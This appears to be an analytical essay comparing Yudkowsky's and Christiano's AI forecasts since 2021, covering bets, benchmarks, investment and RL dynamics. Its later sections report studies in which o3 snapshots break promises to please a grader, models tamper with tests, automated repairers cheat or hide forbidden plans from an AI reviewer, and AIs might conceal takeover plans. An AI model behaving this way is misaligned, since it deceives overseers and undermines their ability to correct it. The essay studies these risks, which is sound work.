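There is a mathematical reason to expect a figure as small as 5%. Suppose a worrier gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a skeptic gives it 1%, a gap of 19 points. Both think a dangerous ability has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the worrier would move to 30% and the skeptic to 1.5%, a gap of 28.5 points. If it doesn't, they would move to 10% and 0.5%, a gap of 9.5 points. The average of the two gaps is 19 points, so both people expect to be as far apart on average as they are now, even though they would learn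 a lot either way.

If two people give a near-term event the same probability, they should expect the gap between their long-term forecasts to stay the same on average after they learn whether it happened. The exception is when one outcome would make the skeptic the more worried of the two. To expect to converge, they usually have to disagree about the near future. Suppose a worrier puts the chance of eventual catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 1%. The worrier thinks a dangerous AI ability has a 75% chance of appearing soon, and the skeptic thinks it has a 25% chance. The worrier would move to 22% if it appears and 14% if it doesn't, and the skeptic would move to 2.5% or 0.5%. If the real chance of it appearing is 50%, the average gap falls from 19 points to 16.5.

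Kokotajlo points out that theories can agree until late, so if Yudkowsky and his critics really do expect the same next five years, they can't expect those years to bring them closer together. Only near-term events that the two sides predict differently are likely to narrow their disagreement. Christiano's search for bets was a search for such events, which makes it relevant to the question of extinction.

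### Agreement about the next thousand years

Another result from the same study seems to support Yudkowsky's claim about endpoints. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worriers. Asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in well-being or the loss of half the population, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the worriers 40%. But they differed enormously about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worrier expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

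So these people agreed more about the distant future than about this century, partly because the thousand-year question covered more outcomes, which would have raised the skeptics' figure anyway. The forecasts for 2097 show that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The skeptics' 30% also falls far short of the near-certainty that Yudkowsky needs.

The experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks in the tournament were closer than the skeptics', but this gives limited reason to trust the experts more about extinction, because the two groups largely agreed about powerful AI. Faster progress makes it more likely that powerful AI arrives soon, but the skeptics already expected it by 2100. They doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and that society would fail to respond. Benchmark results, such as an AI winning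 an Olympiad medal, have little bearing on these doubts.

### What 2030 can settle and 2100 can't

The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, along with most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. AI experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. Researchers will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over three years also did well over eight. That would be evidence about whether forecasting skill lasts, but not yet about whether it extends to unprecedented events.

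The institute has also started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will compare the accuracy of different schools of thought, with monthly rounds of questions planned through 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, which returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating such questions shows whether people change their long-range forecasts when near-term results surprise them. By the arithmetic, they should if their near-term and long-range forecasts share a premise.

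The forecasts for 2100 remain unscored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasting tournaments work poorly for such questions, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring people on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but calls extending this to long horizons an open problem.

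Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe might settle little. The worriers in the adversarial collaboration gave that outcome an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 99.88%, so it would favor the skeptics by only about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the worriers by about 167 to 1, but people may not survive to use that evidence. More extreme forecasts are easier to test. If people at MIRI put the chance of extinction this century above 80% without a global pause, and Barnett puts it below 20%, then a century with no pause and no extinction would favor Barnett by more than 4 to 1.

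## How each side's forecasts of the path have fared since 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano made more than a dozen forecasts in their conversations of September and November 2021, and five years later we can check many of them. Most came up in passing, without a date or a probability. Yudkowsky hedged nearly all of his, and he doubted that he and Christiano could turn their disagreement into bets.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the problem again that year with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra proposed choosing a basket of AI performance measures and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected such a bet to fall through, because he and Christiano would extrapolate the same trends. He also expected most benchmark trends to continue, because people tune systems to do well on benchmarks. He was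 more interested in questions where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, since Christiano could earn credit by beating them.

### Eight percent against sixteen

Christiano and Yudkowsky did settle on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could win a gold medal in that contest under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", adding that he would have to look into the subject before naming a higher figure. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

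The deadline caused some confusion, which in the end made no difference. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before that summer's contest.

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems took two to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five problems within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, working in ordinary language, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It scored 35 points, and the contest's graders certified the result. OpenAI also announced a gold. According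 to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), no AI had reached the gold threshold before. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned what Christiano calls one bit of credit. Someone who had trusted them equally should now, on this evidence alone, trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). But both men thought a gold was unlikely, and anyone who had given it a 50% chance would have beaten Yudkowsky by more than he beat Christiano.

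Christiano was narrowly right about the hardest problem. The rule he had written for picking it gave problem 6, unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it gave problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, but failed on problem 3. In 2025 the rule gave problem 6, and neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved it. The 2026 contest came too late to count. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each had a model with full marks, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants reached.

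### Fast progress or a jump?

Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. It would suggest to him that engineering effort and social facts, rather than the gradual growth of models, limit the speed of takeoff. But few people had worked on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate, so he thought a surprise there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

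The medal was better evidence that progress was fast than that it had jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AIs solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that Gemini could solve a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI concludes that the new models were mainly more reliable, since they got five proofs right with a single submission each.

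That doesn't rule out a jump, because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50 and so gave an AI almost no chance to show one. The yearly results are more useful. The best AI scores were 28, 35 and 42, which is one more problem each year, though the problems change and 42 is the maximum score.

A gradualist should conclude from the olympiad that AI is moving faster than expected. It's less clear whether Christiano should also raise his probability of a hard takeoff to 50%. The winning models came from rich companies in a very crowded field, which is where he expects progress to come from. But he named the figure in advance and has criticized Yudkowsky for interpreting events only after they happen, so he would need a good reason not to make the change he promised.

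### The Atari result

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano's view. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, so the gain in efficiency might have been as large as 2,000-fold. That estimate shrank as he and Christiano talked. MuZero had reached a higher level of play with its extra frames, and the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that EfficientZero was about four times as efficient. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold.

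DeepMind then published similar work, so outsiders hadn't pulled ahead of it after all. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was standard for software and told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning the evidence had favored Christiano's view.

He added that nobody should judge the two views by one result. Even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look smooth, so Christiano would steadily gain small points and Yudkowsky would win them back "once every year or two". At that rate, Yudkowsky should have had several wins since then.

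ChatGPT is probably the best candidate for a big jump in income. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $28 million in 2022, the year it released the chatbot, and was running at about $1.6 billion a year by the end of 2023. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on such a jump, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as coding tools or AI companions, and ChatGPT roughly fits that description. But developers had been able to use nearly as capable models for months, so the jump was in how many people used AI rather than in what it could do. OpenAI had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars before that revenue arrived, and Christiano had allowed for profits suddenly catching up with spending.

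### Coding, research and investment

Christiano's forecast that coding assistants would start out poor and improve in steps has held up well. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, Anthropic's successive models scored 49% in October 2024, 62% in February 2025, 73% in May and 81% in November.

He also expected them to speed up programming very significantly. The size of that effect depends on what one counts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and the number of code changes each proposed did double. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised software releases, which bring that work to users, by only 30%.

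His revenue forecast was far too low. He suggested that Codex might quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even from $10 million, five doublings would give $320 million. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2025, only months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November 2026.

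This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's forecast was right, though, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leaped ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano's more basic rule, that the returns on research don't vastly exceed its cost, also held. Anthropic's costs slightly exceeded its sales in that quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million.

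Spending has grown roughly as Christiano expected. He expected things to "get crazy" when Google was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production was expanding enormously and investors were bidding up AI companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $230 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, with a growing share going to data centers. In early 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Most of this money buys equipment rather than research, so it isn't quite what he described. Anthropic's filing lists a further $895 billion or so in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

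Christiano had said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over all previous years to $1 trillion in a single year. The four companies' spending has instead grown by about two thirds a year, which is very fast but gives everyone time to notice.

Christiano also predicted that AI would gradually automate AI research before "the end of the world" (Yudkowsky's phrase, which both were using by then). This has started. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods to their forecasts of when AI will automate coding, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people who work with it. But Christiano specifically forecast that AI would double the speed of the whole field, after accounting for all the practical bottlenecks, and estimates for single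 laboratories can't settle whether he was right.

Christiano gave some quick medians and odds for 2024 when Yudkowsky pressed him, and they did reasonably well. He expected real-time translation about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker's, which chatbots could more or less provide by then. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of full self-driving cars and, if Tesla failed, gave Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of big American cities. Neither happened. His guess that Google would have a large lead in translation did less well, because general-purpose models from several companies could also translate.

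### Nvidia's markup

Christiano's clearest miss so far concerns Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. In September 2021 he said that Nvidia sold its chips at a tenfold markup, and that this couldn't last because Google and others were catching up. He expected an eventual move away from Nvidia's type of chip and worse returns for Nvidia's shares than for those of other companies exposed to AI, but he set no deadline. Yudkowsky remarked that the markup seemed "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs" to begin with.

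Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025. This means it went from charging about 2.9 times what its products cost to make to charging four times. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't test the tenfold markup directly, but they moved against his forecast. Christiano was happy to compare Nvidia with TSMC, which manufactures its chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times.

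He was open about the risk. He had lost the same bet the year before and said the loss only made him like the bet more. Google's own chips have since become serious competition, so the markup may still fall.

The miss matters to the larger argument because Christiano relies on competition to stop anyone getting far ahead. If a chip company can keep a large lead for five years with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, an AI company might too. But Yudkowsky deserves no credit for the miss, because he told Christiano that he had no counterprediction. He also said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, and Christiano did worse than the market.

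### Trillions of dollars and ordinary growth

Yudkowsky made his riskiest forecast in reply to Christiano, who expected trillions of dollars of AI investment and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" under his model, though he hoped they could find something earlier to bet on. He expected bureaucracy to hold AI back. He could imagine exceptions, such as a chatbot that persuaded hundreds of millions of people to hand over much of their income, but he stressed that this wasn't his main prediction.

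Revenue hasn't reached the trillions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, for a total of about $118 billion. Investment has come much closer. Four companies together planned about two thirds of a trillion dollars of capital spending for 2026, and at the recent growth rate that would pass a trillion in 2027.

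Yudkowsky's reason for the forecast has proved less accurate than the forecast itself. He said the main way to get rapidly rising investment was for AI to make huge profits that regulators couldn't effectively prohibit. Investors have instead put in enormous sums years ahead of the profits, as Christiano said they would. Yudkowsky was right that software would escape regulators more easily than medicine or housing, but he seems to have underestimated how much money could go into software.

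He has done better on world output, which he expected to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. The International Monetary Fund puts growth at a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, about the same as in the decade before the pandemic. But Christiano would also expect this at this stage, since the four-year doubling of output he predicts comes later.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what comes next. Christiano thought a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe was very likely, whereas it seemed "genuinely hard" to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky didn't rule it out, and said he would be happy to agree that it looked like the beginning of Christiano's story if the growth clearly came from AI. There has been no growth like that yet.

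Yudkowsky's forecast about AI companions was partly a joke, but parts of it look accurate so far. Christiano had asked what the world might look like in ten years if AI had become a big deal without becoming generally intelligent. Yudkowsky thought we could see, among other things, "GPT-6 powered anime waifus", meaning artificial girlfriends in the style of Japanese cartoons. He imagined them as a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a loud and arguably justified source of moral panic.

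The panic arrived early. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, and in 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots. Elon Musk's xAI released a flirtatious anime character that same year. A Gallup study that 404 Media described in November 2026 found that a third of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. Estimates put the 2025 revenue of dedicated companion apps at around $120 million, roughly a thousandth of the figure he imagined, though many people use general chatbots for company. His forecast runs until 2031, and Christiano never disagreed with him about it.

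Yudkowsky made the last of these forecasts when Christiano mentioned AI doing all of AI research. He said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world and "hence doesn't happen", but added that he didn't want to sound very definite before he understood what it meant. In November he went a bit further, saying that AI replacing humans at designing better robots sounded as if the world was about to end or had already ended. Nobody can score this forecast yet, because AI doesn't yet do all of AI research.

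### The program in the basement

Yudkowsky's critics often cite a forecast from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He expected AI to take off when somebody wrote a program that could improve its own source code, and he thought a small team might do it. People often call this "a brain in a box in a basement." The most capable systems today are huge neural networks that rich companies train on much of the world's text at enormous cost.

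Yudkowsky admits he was wrong, but he and his critics disagree about how. When Christiano told him in 2021 that his views had done badly between 2015 and 2020, Yudkowsky answered that events had gone further towards his side of the debate with Hanson than he had argued, "which sure is a case of me being wrong" (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Hanson had expected separate tools for separate jobs, but GPT-3 could do many things without improving its own code. In November Yudkowsky said that arguing with Hanson had left him "much too conservative about timelines and early generalization speed".

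Yudkowsky has a point about generality. But he and Hanson also disagreed about whether a capable AI would depend more on clever design or on a vast store of knowledge. Hanson said knowledge, and training on enormous amounts of text looks closer to his answer. If Yudkowsky places every surprise on a single scale between Hanson's views and his own, he will miss the ones that favored Hanson on this separate question.

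Yudkowsky had adjusted his expectations by November 2021. Karnofsky asked him whether he still thought a team with a few million dollars a year might overtake laboratories with budgets above a billion. Yudkowsky said this was still possible but not what he mainly expected, because most of the interesting results now came from people with huge computing budgets, which had been much less true in 2008.

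His old forecast and his claim about extinction both assumed that minds above some level can keep improving themselves. In 2008 he pictured an AI reading and editing its own code. A modern network consists of weights that nobody can read well, and training a better one takes a large data center and a lot of time. The forecast's failure is therefore a reason to expect slower self-improvement. It weakens the extinction claim only slightly, because that claim requires only that the improvement continue, and it doesn't affect the premise that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources.

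The premise about training is newer. In 2008 Yudkowsky mainly worried that programmers wouldn't know how to write human values into code, and now he worries that gradient descent won't produce the intended aims. He has reached the same conclusion from two different accounts of how people build AI. The danger may not depend on the method, which is what he means when he says that many paths lead to the same end. He may also have been convinced already and found a new argument when the technology changed. His record is consistent with both explanations, but it contains no successful early forecast about training that would support the premise on which the extinction claim most depends.

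### A similar fear with dates attached

Kokotajlo shares much of MIRI's fear, but he has been describing the path in detail since August 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* through the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads. In that scenario, AI makes one leading company's progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026, four times faster in March 2027 and about 50 times faster by September 2027. The scenario has two endings, and in one AI exterminates humanity in 2030.

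The path to this ending is a faster version of Christiano's. AI gradually speeds up research and more than doubles its pace well before anyone dies. The world economy doesn't have time to double over four years first, so Christiano wouldn't call it a slow takeoff.

In early 2026, the project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had moved at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028.

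The forecasters' own dates have moved a good deal. The dates are for a milestone called the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August update by Lifland and colleagues moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

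The change in November was much larger. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed progress. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

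After a year and a half of revisions, they are roughly back at the dates in the original scenario. They deserve credit for letting readers follow the changes, but such large changes in so short a time also support Yudkowsky's view that timing is hard to predict. None of the grading is evidence about whether the AI would kill anyone. In the scenario, that depends partly on how the company's managers react to signs that its AI is misaligned, which can't be predicted from benchmark scores.

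### Which forecasts could have told the two views apart

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | Could it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Yudkowsky 16%, Christiano 8%) | Happened | Yes, slightly, in Yudkowsky's favor |
| EfficientZero as a huge jump (Yudkowsky) | About fourfold, in line with earlier gains | Yes, slightly, in Christiano's favor |
| Coding assistants improving by steps (Christiano) | Right about ability, much too low on revenue | Barely, since Yudkowsky allowed for almost anything |
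| Nvidia losing its markup (Christiano) | Wrong so far | No, Yudkowsky made no counterprediction |
| Trillions in AI investment and revenue (Christiano yes, Yudkowsky no) | Investment approaching a trillion a year, revenue far below | Yes, and investment is moving Christiano's way |
| World output staying on trend until the end (Yudkowsky) | On trend | Not yet |
| Companions as a moral panic and a huge industry (Yudkowsky) | Panic yes, huge industry no | No |
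| AI automating AI research gradually (Christiano) | Under way | Yes, once it goes further |
| AI doing all AI research only after the end (Yudkowsky) | Untested | Yes |

Only the first two rows of the table cover resolved questions on which the two men had disagreed, and those results roughly cancel out. The table therefore doesn't show that either man is clearly the better forecaster. Christiano gave numbers for revenue, shares and medals, which gave him more chances to be wrong, and he was wrong several times.

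The last two rows matter most, and they may be settled soon if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Christiano expects AI to take over AI research in stages, with time for people to see it happening. If AI did all the research at a leading company for a year and the world were still much as it was, Yudkowsky's picture of the path would be wrong, even with his hedge, and he would have to defend his forecast of the outcome without that picture.

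## Whether the path can change the ending

Having time to watch AI take over AI research matters only if people can use that time to change where AI ends up. If they can, forecasting the endpoint also requires forecasting what people will do.

Suppose catastrophe has a 99% chance if the world carries on as it is, and a 30% chance if companies and governments slow down and check every new system carefully. Someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe must then think there is less than a 6% chance that they will slow down and check. If that chance were one in three, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 76%. Being 95% sure therefore requires a confident forecast about politics in the years before superintelligence, the sort of thing Yudkowsky says he can't predict. He can avoid making that forecast only by arguing that caution would barely reduce the risk, so that both figures are close to 99%.

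A process is path dependent if its final state depends on what happened along the way, as in the random walk with two trapdoors. AI development could be path dependent because different ways of building AI produce minds with different aims. Its outcome could also depend on whether people change course when something goes wrong.

### One red ball and one blue

Mathematicians study path dependence with Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same color. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles, but it can settle at any value. After 100 draws, every number of red balls from 1 to 101 is equally likely. The early draws matter most, because each one makes its own color more likely from then on.

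If you start with nine red balls and one blue, red ends up in the majority about 99.8% of the time, even though the rule favors neither color. If you instead add two balls after drawing red but only one after drawing blue, red's share climbs towards 100% from any start with at least one red ball.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This resembles the urn because a habit the model already has gets more chances to be rewarded. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics" and examines how a model's condition before heavy RL affects the result. When two motives earn the same score, such as wanting to help and wanting to look helpful, training favors neither, and the starting point may decide between them. *The behavioral selection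 model for predicting AI motivations* also treats the outcome as depending on both what training selects and how likely each motive was beforehand. But if one motive scores even slightly better, enough training should favor it from almost any starting point.

### What more training did to o3

The best evidence about which case applies concerns reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is normally hard to see for the reason Soares gave about chatbots, since a model that wants to please its grader usually behaves the same way as one that wants what its developers want.

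The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, style guides and news articles in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy follows whatever it thinks the grader wants, the model is reward-seeking. They made the preferences conflict because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too.

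They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a single RL run without safety training. Most of the tests concerned trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and (as a control) fictional European laws. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

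In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any fake documents.

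This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The method did well in a trial on models the researchers had trained to please a known authority, but it struggled with the one trained to please users. The researchers also can't be sure that the documents changed only the intended beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking a "natural attractor" as RL grows, because trying to please the grader works under almost any grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to tamper with the tests. On one point of style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Some of the difference may come from the documents, which were about OpenAI and so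 had less to do with Kimi. Apart from that, the starting model still seems to have mattered a good deal.

### Why varied training may favor one motive

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. They predict that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward.

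Suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can help about 100 times, while the general strategy of working out what the grader wants can help all 1,000 times. If the same attempts are spread over 500 kinds of task, each trick can help only twice, but the general strategy can still help 1,000 times. Developers like varied training because it makes models more broadly useful, so the same pressure toward the general strategy should appear at one company after another.

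*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raises the variety required by a roughly constant factor. If real models behave like this, the starting point matters in modest training runs but less and less as training grows. Yudkowsky's image of turbulence that subsides at higher altitudes would then fairly describe at least this one trait.

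But this attractor doesn't quite fit his argument, because he and Soares expect an AI to end up with aims that nobody can specify beforehand, and reward-seeking is a fairly specific aim. Reward-seeking also gives whoever controls the grader some control over the model, since the late o3 snapshot mostly kept its promise when it thought honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues expect that control to fail when nobody is grading or when the grader can be fooled, and they say an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the grading process.

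Their method can't tell a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, which seeks reward to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the first kind. A schemer has to keep in mind that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal, and that extra reasoning may disappear if training never uses it. The two kinds of model would look the same in training but might do very different things with power, so the difference matters a lot for the extinction claim. Nobody has yet studied this difference in a system capable of taking power.

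RL can also strengthen traits that developers want. OpenAI reports that training models on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits improved their results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. These models may have become better behaved, or they may have learned that graders reward good behavior. One way to find out would be to change what the models believe about the grader and see whether their behavior changes.

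### AI that repairs AI

Gradualists hope that AI will help fix AI before anything irreversible happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a version of this idea on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and a willingness to help with disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, got a score and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers or using the test questions.

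The researchers scored the new method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and perfect performance. They combined the results of several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%.

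The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had also suggested methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on each. This comparison favors the AI, because each human idea got a single attempt, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150. The agents did show that they can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

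Another trial came closer to what gradualists hope for. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the repaired snapshot scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. So as far as the audit could detect, a weaker model mostly corrected a stronger one, but the gap in ability between them was tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

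The repairers themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck, and occasionally by disguising a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer.

Yudkowsky told Tallinn in 2021 that he expected this sort of research to end badly. He said people would try one fix after another in situations where an AI's plots are easy to spot, until they found one that also seemed to work in somewhat harder situations. That fix would then fail in the situation that killed them. Picking the best of 150 methods carries that risk. Chen and colleagues guarded against it with hidden tests, but those tests covered only behavior that an auditor could recognize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even without sabotage, if it contains systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice.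 Developers who wrongly thought they had aligned the next system would carry on, whereas they could stop if they knew they had failed.

Researchers could test the hopeful studies directly against the worrying ones by checking whether Chen and colleagues' repairs survive extensive RL on other tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't check this, and that kind of RL made o3 more reward-seeking. If the repairs lasted through a long training run, developers would have real influence over where training ends up, but if they wore off, the attractor would seem strong enough to overcome at least this sort of effort.

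### Yudkowsky's forecast about warnings

In the same exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky predicted that if developers saw an AI openly plotting to take over, they would find a reason it was fine to proceed, perhaps after training away the visible signs. Once the AI learned to hide its plans, he expected them to conclude that their latest fix had worked. He wouldn't predict which excuses they would use, because he didn't want to give them ideas.

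He expected little more from governments. Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans, he wrote, and institutions had changed very little in response. No one in Congress seemed to be treating it as a warning to prepare for a worse pandemic. He thought that after an AI disaster, as after the attacks of 11 September 2001, bureaucracies might see a "golden opportunity to flex their muscles" and ask for bigger budgets. He allowed that governments might react, but thought it much less likely that they would do any particular thing that helped.

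His examples are more mixed than he suggests. American regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, when the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. After 9/11, Congress set up a new airport security agency within ten weeks and airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, which was a sensible response to hijacking. The United States also invaded Iraq, which had no part in the attacks. Large shocks can produce fast and expensive responses, but not all of them address the problem. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that any specific response would prevent a disaster, but not to be sure that none would.

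Christiano wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and everyone is probably already freaking out. Yudkowsky answered that it is pleasant to imagine some big event that proves us right and suddenly gets our favorite policies considered. He has a point, because a gradual path gives people more chances to respond but doesn't make them respond well.

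### Pauses and laws in 2026

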